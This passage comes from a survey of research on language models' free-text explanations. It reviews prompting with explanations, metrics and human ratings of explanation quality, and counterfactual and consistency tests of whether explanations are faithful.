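For GPT-4o-mini and Llama-70B, an instruction to reason worked about as well as explained examples, or slightly better. The two smaller models gained much more from explained examples. Mistral did worse on Boolean Expressions when told to think step by step than when given plain examples, so it seems to have needed a demonstration. This reverses the pattern of 2022, when only the largest models benefited from explanations, probably because large models have since learned to reason on request.

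On ECQA and e-SNLI, thinking step by step did not help. Examples did help, and on e-SNLI they raised accuracy by 13 points without any explanations. A few labelled pairs may show the boundary between "neutral" and "entailment" better than reasoning can. Dhaini and colleagues did not test plain examples with an instruction to reason, but Honda and Oka did.

The order of the output may also explain why self-written explanations did poorly. In that condition, the instruction asked for the answer first, but the examples in the prompt put the explanation first. Llama-70B answered before explaining in one printed ECQA output, while Llama-8B explained first in a Boolean Expressions output. If models often answered first on SNARKS, they could not reason before answering, which would fit their score of 55.6%, compared with 80% for outside explanations. Two outputs are too few to establish this, but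 they show that the order varied, so the comparison between sources does not test only whose explanations are better.

### Explanations that do not match

Dhaini and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and swapped the explanations. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini's explanations. Within each row, the method of selecting examples stays the same, and the last column is calculated from the reported drop in accuracy.

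| Dataset | No explanations | Matching | Swapped within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 64.6 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Boolean Expressions | 73.2 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal Judgment | 62.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 |

On SNARKS, swapped explanations kept most of the gain from matching explanations. Even an explanation of the wrong pair of statements apparently led the model to look for irony before answering. On ECQA, e-SNLI and Causal Judgment, where matching explanations had not helped much, the model did considerably worse with swapped explanations than with none.

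Another test used explanations from a different dataset, so Boolean formulas, for instance, came with explanations of why a remark was sarcastic. Accuracy fell on every dataset, by 2.9 to 11.3 points compared with matching explanations. On Boolean Expressions it fell 9 points but stayed above 80%, well ahead of plain examples. Explanations of sarcasm cannot teach a model logic, so this part of the gain must come from the format, which leads the model to write something before it answers.

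Explanations of sarcasm did less harm there than GPT-4o-mini's explanations of other formulas. An explanation swapped in from another formula may conclude that an expression is true just before the prompt gives the answer as false, which teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. An explanation about sarcasm is irrelevant but does not contradict the answer.

### Are more faithful explanations more useful?

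Dhaini and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations make better examples when they score higher for faithfulness. They used two scores. The first is based on editing the explanation to support another answer and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. The second averages three tests, including a similar edit and a check of whether removing important words affects the model. The two scores disagreed on about half of the explanations, and neither directly measures what led the model to its prediction.

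The researchers then filled prompts with the six examples whose explanations scored highest or lowest. Accuracy here is averaged over all six datasets.

| How they chose the examples | Without explanations | With self-written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Highest on the combined score | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Highest on the editing score | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| Lowest on the combined score | – | 67.1 |
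| Lowest on the editing score | – | 66.5 |

Choosing examples with the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point. But even when the prompt left the explanations out, those examples did better than random ones by 2.5 points or more. Including their explanations added less than half a point. Selecting by faithfulness therefore appears to have helped by finding useful examples rather than useful explanations.

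On GSM8K, Llama-70B scored 55.2% with randomly chosen self-written explanations and 90.2% with those highest on the combined score. It scored 88.4% with the same examples and no explanations, so the gap is mostly harm from the random explanations and is weak evidence that faithfulness helps. Across the other datasets, choosing explanations by the combined score slightly lowered average accuracy.

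The losses from the least faithful explanations are just as uneven. With the editing score, they come mainly from GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five datasets, average accuracy was 73.7% with the lowest-scoring explanations, 72.0% with the highest-scoring ones and 70.9% with randomly chosen ones. With the combined score, much of the loss comes from Llama-8B on ECQA, where accuracy fell from 78.0% to 23.0%, close to chance for a choice of five answers.

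It is also unclear what these explanations could be faithful to, because they defend labels that the model was given rather than explain predictions that it made. Dhaini and colleagues took examples that the model had originally got wrong and had it write new explanations for the correct labels. This made sense for teaching the task, since on five of the datasets the new explanations gave accuracy 4.7 points higher on average than explanations of the original wrong answers.

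## How is the quality of an explanation judged?

BLEU failed to register serious faults in the explanations for e-HANS, and the way it is calculated shows why. Let *p*₁ be the share of the words in a generated explanation that also occur in the reference, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = 100 · B · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4),

where B lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

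### Overlap with a human explanation

Suppose the premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench in the park", the hypothesis is "The man is awake", and the reference explanation for "contradiction" is "A man who is sleeping on a bench in the park is not awake". A model writes the same sentence but ends it with "asleep", which makes it false. Of its 14 words, 13 match the reference, as do 12 of its 13 two-word sequences, 11 of its 12 three-word sequences and 10 of its 11 four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of the product of these shares, which is 10/14, so it falls only from 100 to 92.

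Replacing "bench" with "seat" doesn't make the explanation worse, but it lowers the score more, to 78, because the word is in the middle of the sentence, where changing it breaks more sequences. "Nobody sleeps and stays awake at once" is a good explanation, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

BERTScore compares words by the vectors that BERT assigns to them, so it gives credit for paraphrases. It would probably miss the false ending too, since "awake" and "asleep" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

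In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote about images. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two scores put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.293, and the usual four-word version of BLEU reached 0.216. On a version of e-SNLI with an image as the premise, the correlations were only 0.189 and 0.139.

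Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, had people rate explanations from models whose BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0. Even large differences in automatic scores were not reflected in the ratings. In one example, the premise describes happy people passing an accordion player, and the hypothesis describes angry people glaring at a mime. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote "Happy people are not angry people", which concisely identifies one contradiction but shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The reference mostly repeats the two sentences with "either" and "or" between them, so a closer match would not have been a better explanation.

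The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommends that all work on free-text explanations include some human evaluation, even if only on a sample.

### Human ratings

FEB, Marasović and colleagues' benchmark for models that learn to explain from 48 training examples, has a standard procedure for judging explanations. On three of its four tasks, annotators must first pick the correct label themselves, which checks that they understand the problem. They then see a human explanation and a generated one, and for each they answer "Does the explanation justify the answer?" "Yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people rate each of 360 examples per model, all of which the model labelled correctly. The plausibility score is the average rating, expressed as a percentage.

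GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6% and the human ones 76.3%. The gap was widest on e-SNLI (42.4% against 77.4%) and ComVE (42.2% against 77.2%). SBIC raised GPT-3's average because every inoffensive post has the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which is easy to learn and hard to fault. On offensive posts alone, GPT-3's explanations scored 52.6% and the human ones 64.9%. People also had trouble explaining entailment, where their explanations scored 63.5% and GPT-3's 27.1%.

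The e-SNLI results also show how little BERTScore reveals about plausibility. Marasović and colleagues gave a BERTScore of zero to any explanation of a wrong label, so the score they report mostly follows accuracy. Dividing it by accuracy gives the approximate score for correctly labelled examples alone:

| Model | Accuracy | BERTScore as reported | BERTScore when the label is right | Plausibility |
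|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 200M parameters | 79.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| T5, 770M | 84.8 | 76.6 | 90.3 | 32.7 |
| T5, 2.8B | 87.4 | 79.1 | 90.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 65.4 | 59.8 | 91.4 | 42.4 |

GPT-3 has the lowest BERTScore in the figures as originally reported. The corrected BERTScores rank the models in the same order as the human ratings, but the corrected scores span 1.4 points, while plausibility scores span almost 26.

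Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, found what looks like the opposite, that crowdworkers often prefer GPT-3's explanations to those in existing datasets. They showed workers a human explanation and a GPT-3 explanation for the same example and asked which was better. They prompted GPT-3 either with explanations from the dataset or with explanations they had carefully written themselves. The table gives the preferences as percentages.

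| Dataset | Explanations in GPT-3's prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | From the dataset | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

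These results conflict less than they appear to. Workers clearly preferred GPT-3's explanations to human ones only on CoS-E, which Marasović and colleagues left out of FEB because it was too noisy. When GPT-3 learned from dataset explanations, as it did in FEB, workers preferred the human ones on both ECQA and e-SNLI. Much of GPT-3's improvement came from better prompts. The human explanations from ECQA also differed. FEB used only the part of each explanation that supports the right answer, while the full ECQA paragraphs also reject the wrong ones, and workers often thought they contained too much information.

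A preference for one explanation over another also doesn't show that either is good. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether each GPT-3 explanation was acceptable, all three raters accepted the explanation for only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of NLI pairs. These results are consistent with a plausibility score of about 50%.

Neither study tested explanations of wrong labels. Marasović and colleagues rated explanations only for examples that the model got right, and Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct label before it generated an explanation. So these ratings do not show how convincing GPT-3's explanations are when its predictions are wrong, which matters to anyone using explanations to check predictions.

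Raters also disagree. FEB measures their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.12 for GPT-3's explanations on ECQA. Raters also don't always favour the explanations that best serve their purpose. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' data, acceptability correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22) or with whether the explanation added new information (0.05).

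The 51% figure describes an early version of GPT-3, not the current state of the art. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers rate explanations of answers to 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a commonsense dataset. An explanation scored −1 if it did not support the answer and otherwise 0 to 3 for how much new information it added. GPT-4 averaged 2.69, GPT-3.5 2.32, Llama-2-7B 1.16 and the much smaller Flan-T5 Large 0.39. GPT-4 scored close to the top of the scale, but the workers did not rate human explanations alongside it, so we can't tell whether its explanations were as good as human ones. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4's release in 2023 and would probably do at least as well, though this is a guess based on the trend.

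### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have trained models to predict them. Wiegreffe and colleagues used their workers' judgments to train a filter that picks the best of several GPT-3 explanations. Yang and colleagues later used the largest version of this filter, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, to estimate how likely an explanation is to be acceptable, and they used that estimate as a score that requires no reference explanation.

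They compared it with three general-purpose judges, all built on Llama models and trained to assess generated text. The test used 1,560 explanations that 13 of their fine-tuned models wrote for examples from an NLI dataset, a fact-checking dataset and a set of machine-written summaries. Three people answered FEB's question about each explanation.

| Judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Acceptability score | 0.484 |
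| Themis | 0.387 |
| TigerScore | −0.219 |
| Auto-J | 0.123 |

Yang and colleagues describe a lower TigerScore as better, so its negative correlation is in the expected direction, but it is weak. The Acceptability score did best on all three datasets, including the two unlike the NLI examples it was trained on. Training on a few thousand human judgments of the right kind of text seems to have helped more than general training in assessment.

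A correlation of 0.484 is only moderate, and the Acceptability score is a poor guide to small differences between models. OLMo trained on all of e-SNLI came last on both measures, but it was far below the next-lowest model only in the human ratings (0.408 against 0.589, compared with 0.194 against 0.216 for Acceptability). The other 12 models had human ratings between 0.59 and 0.68, and the two measures often ranked them differently. For example, OLMo trained on all of e-FEVER got a slightly higher human rating than OLMo trained on 16 examples per label (0.656 against 0.631) but a much lower Acceptability score (0.311 against 0.423).

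It is now common to prompt a large language model to grade explanations without training it for the task. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) cites an experiment on 20 language datasets in which models' agreement with human annotators varied greatly across datasets. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which proposes a framework for such grading, notes that results also depend on the prompt's wording and the model used.

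Three studies from 2026 suggest that agreement depends heavily on the criterion, though none of them tested sentences that justify a classifier's label:

- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) graded explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Model judges and people had a kappa of 0.86 on task accuracy and 0.75 on the quality of the description, but 0.48 on whether the plan for validating the explanation was sound. People agreed less with each other on that criterion too.
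- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) used 24 explanations of software failures and 12 human raters. Agreement was high on whether an explanation gave the cause and a course of action, and lower on whether it was brief enough, a point on which the human raters were never unanimous.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) had models judge highlights in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Most reached at best a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert, and they often disagreed about the same document. With only 30 documents, even that level of agreement is uncertain.

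Models seem to judge explanations most reliably when people already agree on what to look for. On subjective criteria, consistent verdicts from a model may reflect only one opinion.

### Information beyond the label

An explanation can be fluent and true but still useless. A model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls this a vacuous explanation because it only combines the question with the answer. Older measures score an explanation by how much it helps another model predict the label, so a vacuous explanation gets a very high score because it contains the label.

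REV gives the vacuous explanation to both sides of the comparison. Let *b* be the vacuous explanation, *e* the real one and *y* the label. Two T5 models learn to predict *y*, one from *b* alone (call its probability *g*′) and the other from *e* and *b* together (*g*). The score is

REV = log *g*(*y* | *e*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*).

If reading *e* raises the probability of the label from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If *e* only repeats *b*, the probability should stay the same and REV should be zero. An explanation that supports a different label gets a negative score.

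On ECQA, REV ranked human explanations above three kinds of generated explanation, and its ranking of all four sources matched the crowdworkers'. The average REV of human explanations was 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which fits what is known about those datasets. On e-SNLI it was only 0.08, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many template explanations of the form "A implies B".

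The low e-SNLI score may also reflect a ceiling on REV. Since no probability exceeds 1, REV cannot exceed −log *g*′(*y* | *b*). For an NLI pair, *b* paraphrases "premise implies hypothesis" or "premise contradicts hypothesis", so a model can easily infer the label from it. That would put *g*′(*y* | *b*) near 1, and even an excellent explanation would then score close to zero at most. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to REV in general.

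Their own measure, RORA, tries to remove the leak from the explanation itself. It has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to reason, the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the label away.
2. A T5 rewrites those words to suit each possible label in turn, while the correct label stays attached. "The answer is true" may become "The answer is false" in an example still labelled true.
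3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in one version but not in another.

The score is how much the log-probability of the correct label rises, on average, when this evaluator replaces one that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA by adding leaks to explanations. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A good measure should give these facts about the same score with or without "The answer is True" at the end, and score them well above a bare statement of the answer.

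| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Question and answer restated | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Gain in accuracy from reading the explanation | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. RORA passes the test. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer and a negative score to the facts. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, an earlier attempt to correct for leaks, could not score the two columns with an explicit answer, because it needs some explanations that do not leak the answer. For individual explanations by the four language models, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's.

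RORA's success depends partly on the strength of the penalty in its third step. If the penalty is too weak, leaks still raise the score, and if it is far too strong, every explanation scores close to zero. RORA also scored GPT-4's explanations more than twice as high as the human ones (0.283 against 0.115). Jiang and colleagues point out that the human explanations list facts without explaining the steps between them, so part of the difference may reflect how easy the reasoning is to follow.

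Neither measure checks whether an explanation is true, so an invented fact that supports the label can score as well as a real one. An explanation that defends a wrong answer well can also get a high REV score. Chen and colleagues applied REV to the reasoning that two models wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and Google's LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3.

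### Evidence that the scores leave out

REV and RORA use probabilities from separate evaluator models. These evaluators are trained on the task and have no access to the internals of the model that wrote the explanation, so the scores don't measure that model. BLEU and BERTScore compare the explanation with a reference text. Human raters and model judges are given the input, the label and the explanation.

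None of these measures uses evidence of how the model reached its prediction. If a classifier that only counted shared words wrote the same explanation as one that relied on their meaning, both would get the same score. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness to future work. Testing it requires an experiment on the classifier, such as changing the input and checking whether the label and explanation change.

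## How is faithfulness tested by editing inputs, and do the tests work?

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind. They checked two conditions that a faithful explanation should meet, though meeting them doesn't prove faithfulness. They pointed out that a large network could learn to label inputs and to imitate human explanations as separate skills, in which case its explanations would have little to do with its labels. The tests used label-first T5 models with 220 million parameters on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

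### Two minimum conditions

One condition is robustness equivalence, which means that noise in the input should disturb the label and the explanation to a similar degree. T5 converts each input token into a list of numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² to those numbers, and gradually raised σ². They tracked label accuracy and explanation quality, measured by how much an explanation helped another model find the correct answer.

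On the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most sharply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger".

The other condition, feature importance agreement, is that the words that matter for the label should also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this separately for the label and the explanation, using gradients to estimate how much a tiny change in each input token would alter the model's output. They then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens and retrained the model. Masking the tokens that mattered for the explanation hurt label accuracy more than masking random tokens did, and masking the tokens that mattered for the label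 hurt the explanations more. The models met both conditions on all three datasets.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call these conditions necessary but not sufficient. For example, the imaginary model that labelled the sentences about the judge and the actor by counting shared words could meet both conditions, even though its explanation leaves out the word counting. Its label depends on "judge", "actor" and "paid", and so does its explanation, which restates both sentences. Enough noise would ruin both outputs. The noise condition seems especially easy to meet, because noise that makes the input unreadable should spoil anything the network writes.

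### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, devised two tests that can catch individual explanations. The better known is the counterfactual test:

1. The model labels an input and explains the label.
2. The researchers insert a word, or a few consecutive words, and run the model again.
3. If the label changes, they conclude that the insertion made the difference. If not, they try other words and positions.
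4. They look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appears, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction became "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

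Atanasova and colleagues chose words to insert in two ways. The first was to put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The second used an editor, a T5 model trained to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label. They gave the editor a label the classifier had not predicted, and it suggested words that might change the prediction to that label. Both methods tried four candidates at each of four positions.

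The tests used T5 models in four arrangements. In two, a single model produced both the label and the explanation. The other two were pipelines that included the input. The table gives the range across all four, counting success with either kind of insertion.

| Dataset | Inputs whose label changed | Explanation omits the insertion, share of changed labels | Explanation omits the insertion, share of all inputs |
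|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last two columns count the same failures but divide by different totals. Suppose insertions change the label for 200 of 1,000 inputs, and 80 of the 200 new explanations omit the inserted word. Those 80 failures are 40% of the changed labels but 8% of all inputs. Researchers call both figures unfaithfulness. Wang and Atanasova (2025) use the share of changed labels when they report, in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, that their method lowered unfaithfulness from 54.81% to 36.02%.

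Neither figure estimates how many of a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The test covers only explanations of edited inputs where the edit changed the label. The share of all inputs also depends on how many words and positions the researchers try, since trying more can raise it but not lower it.

Camburu and colleagues had suggested that a pipeline might give more faithful explanations than a single model that both predicts and explains, but Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking. When they combined both kinds of insertion, the pipeline that explains before choosing a label did worse than its single-model counterpart on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points, measured over all inputs.

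### What a missing word proves

In another example, the premise is "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar". The model predicted "contradiction" and explained that two women are not three women. Inserting "together" before "at a bar" changed the prediction to "entailment" and the explanation to "Two women are three women." The new explanation fails the test because it omits "together". But the added word may have made the model compare the numbers wrongly. If so, the explanation accurately describes the mistake and omits only what triggered it.

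Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion may shift a model's focus to other words. They expect this to be rare but did not check. They also accept that an explanation that omits the inserted word may still reflect other factors that contributed to the prediction. The omission is therefore good evidence that the explanation is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the reason it gives is false.

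The models may omit some inserted words because those words are rare in the human explanations they learned to write from, whatever effect the words have on the label. "Ardently" and "semi-formal", two of the random insertions, are probably rare there. On e-SNLI, explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words in all four arrangements, and Atanasova and colleagues also suspect that rarity is the reason. They read 800 explanations and found none that paraphrased the insertion.

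An explanation can also pass without being faithful. Suppose "kindly" is added to the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The word does not occur in the premise, so the overlap falls and the classifier that counts shared words changes its label. If its explanation is that nobody knows whether the actor paid kindly, the explanation passes because it mentions "kindly", although the word's meaning played no part in the decision.

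### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test by Atanasova and colleagues builds a new input from the reasons given in an explanation. If those reasons led to the original label, the model should give the new input the same label.

For e-SNLI, the researchers built new inputs from explanations that followed a template. One model labelled a pair about people outside a building "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". They turned this into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model labelled the new pair "entailment", so the explanation failed the test. The researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the test pairs this way, because both halves of the template had to be sentences. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether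 the model still picked the same sentence as nonsense. They found no way to rebuild CoS-E questions.

On e-SNLI, 7.7% to 9.7% of all test pairs failed according to the paper's table, although its text gives a figure of up to 14%. The table's range is equivalent to about 17% to 24% of the pairs that could be rebuilt. On ComVE, 23% to 40% failed.

Like a pipeline without the input, this test assumes that an explanation is sufficient on its own, so an explanation that gives only one of two real reasons could fail. That weakness does not easily explain some of the ComVE failures, though. One model rejected "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness" because "Lawyers do not treat people". When given those two sentences to choose between, it rejected the second and gave the explanation "Lawyers treat people", so its first answer did not reflect a consistent position on whether lawyers treat people.

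The size of the gap between datasets also depends on the test. Word insertion found only moderately more failures on ComVE than on e-SNLI, while rebuilding the input found several times as many on ComVE.

### Explanations that repeat everything

A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test (0% unfaithfulness) by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then always includes the inserted word. But such an explanation doesn't show a reader which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identified this flaw and argued that a faithful explanation should mention words that affect the prediction more often than words that don't.

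They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured the total shift in the model's probabilities. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of label *y* before the insertion and *Q*(*y*) the probability after it, the total variation distance is

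TVD = ½ · Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other labels. In one of the researchers' examples, the premise is that four horses are pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama-2-70B gave "neutral" 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, "neutral" fell to 4.9% and "contradiction" rose to 94.4%, so TVD was about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the inserted word.

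The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) repeats this for many insertions and calculates the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word:

CCT = (T₁ − T₀) / SD(TVD) · √(m(1 − m)),

where T₁ is the average TVD when the explanation mentions the word, T₀ the average when it does not, and *m* the share of explanations that mention it. The score is 0 if mentions have no relation to impact and rises towards 1 as the relation strengthens.

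The same group later proposed a simpler version, which replaces TVD with a yes or no for whether the label changed and is easy to calculate by hand. The table uses the same 1,000 inputs, 200 of which change label, with four imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Mentions the word when the label changed | Mentions the word when it did not | Unfaithfulness, share of changed labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
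| Short explanations | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Mentions words at random | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 40% | 0 |
| Longer explanations | 180 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Repeats the input | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 0% | undefined |

The original test gives the first two models the same score, although only the first model's explanations carry information about what mattered. No correlation can be computed for the last model because its mentions never vary.

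Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama-2 models, with 20 examples and their human explanations in each prompt. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Order | Unfaithfulness, share of changed labels | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Label-first | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| e-SNLI | Explanation-first | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA | Label-first | 24.1% | 0.083 |
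| ECQA | Explanation-first | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| ComVE | Label-first | 70.0% | 0.172 |
| ComVE | Explanation-first | 69.2% | 0.238 |

The ECQA explanations rank as the most faithful on the original test but the least faithful on the new one. The model imitated ECQA's long human paragraphs and repeated much of the question, so it mentioned most inserted words whether or not they affected its prediction. Even at the highest correlation, 0.411, mentions account for only about 17% (0.411²) of the variation in impact.

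Explanations written after the label did better on two datasets, even though they cannot influence the label. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which means that the prediction depends on the explanation, from explanatory faithfulness, which means that the explanation reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness is possible only if the explanation comes first. Their test measures explanatory faithfulness, which an explanation written after the label can also have.

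### Length and model size

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* by testing 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. For each of three datasets (e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE), they made 20,000 insertions and kept only the 5% that another model judged most natural. They also told the instruction-tuned models how long to make their explanations, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

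The simpler correlation accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT across models and prompts, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%. So most of the improvement came from comparing words that mattered with words that did not, and using probabilities added little.

But both correlations favour short explanations, especially when few insertions change the label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen2.5-72B. If the first imaginary model in the table still mentioned 60% of the words that matter and 10% of those that don't, but only 14 labels in 1,000 changed, its correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.19. The correlation for the model with longer explanations would fall from 0.32 to 0.09, although neither model's way of explaining had changed. When few labels change, mentioning unimportant words lowers the correlation more than missing important ones.

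To address this, Siegel and colleagues treated the explanation as a detector of important words. For each length instruction, they plotted the share of important words that the explanations mentioned against the share of unimportant ones. They then measured the area under the outer edge of these points, which they call F-AUROC. The score is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information and 1 for perfect ones. If one model produced the short explanations in the table under one instruction and the longer ones under another, it would score 0.805, however often its label changed.

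On F-AUROC, larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each family, and every faithfulness measure rose with accuracy on the task. Atanasova and colleagues' results, from models with 220 million parameters, may therefore not apply to much larger ones. But Siegel and colleagues caution that the trend might not hold where a model's real reason is one that people would object to. The tasks tested common sense, so an accurate model probably uses the same reasons a person would give, and a plausible explanation will often be faithful too.

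One of their examples shows that the problem remains at 72 billion parameters. The premise mentions an older man sweeping the ground and someone else entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the premise was edited to call the building "grayish", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The sweeping may well have influenced both predictions, but a reader could not guess from the explanation that the prediction depended on the colour of a building.

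### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests like these do not measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other and ignore its inner workings. At most, they show that a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, which the paper calls self-consistency. The word-counting model that mentions "kindly" has consistent outputs, but its explanation misdescribes how it decided.

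Their own measure, CC-SHAP, works without inserting words. It uses SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to an output by comparing the model's output with and without that part, across many combinations of the other parts. CC-SHAP calculates each input token's contribution to the prediction and to the explanation, then scores how closely the two patterns match. The score is continuous, can be calculated for a single explanation, and works for both orders.

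CC-SHAP resembles Wiegreffe and colleagues' second condition and has the same weakness. A model that counts the words "judge", "actor" and "paid" and then writes a sentence about them could score well. SHAP also works by changing inputs and observing outputs, so CC-SHAP describes a model's behaviour in more detail but does not reveal its internal computation.

Siegel and colleagues replied that if inserting "joyous" changes the probabilities, the model's decision depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They also doubt that tests of a model's internals would be more reliable. An earlier method tried to use a network's internal activity to detect answers that contradicted information the network had encoded, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features. Siegel and colleagues expect that judging faithfulness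 dependably will require both input edits and tests of internals.

The objection is right about explanations that pass the test, since an explanation can be consistent and still give a false account of the model's reasons. It is less convincing about failures. If a word changes the label and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation has missed a real influence on the decision, whether the test is called a test of faithfulness or of consistency.

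### Models with known reasons

Checking whether a test works requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by changing a model's factual associations so that one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version, while "Rihanna is a lawyer" is not.

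A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which it does so the metric's diagnosticity:

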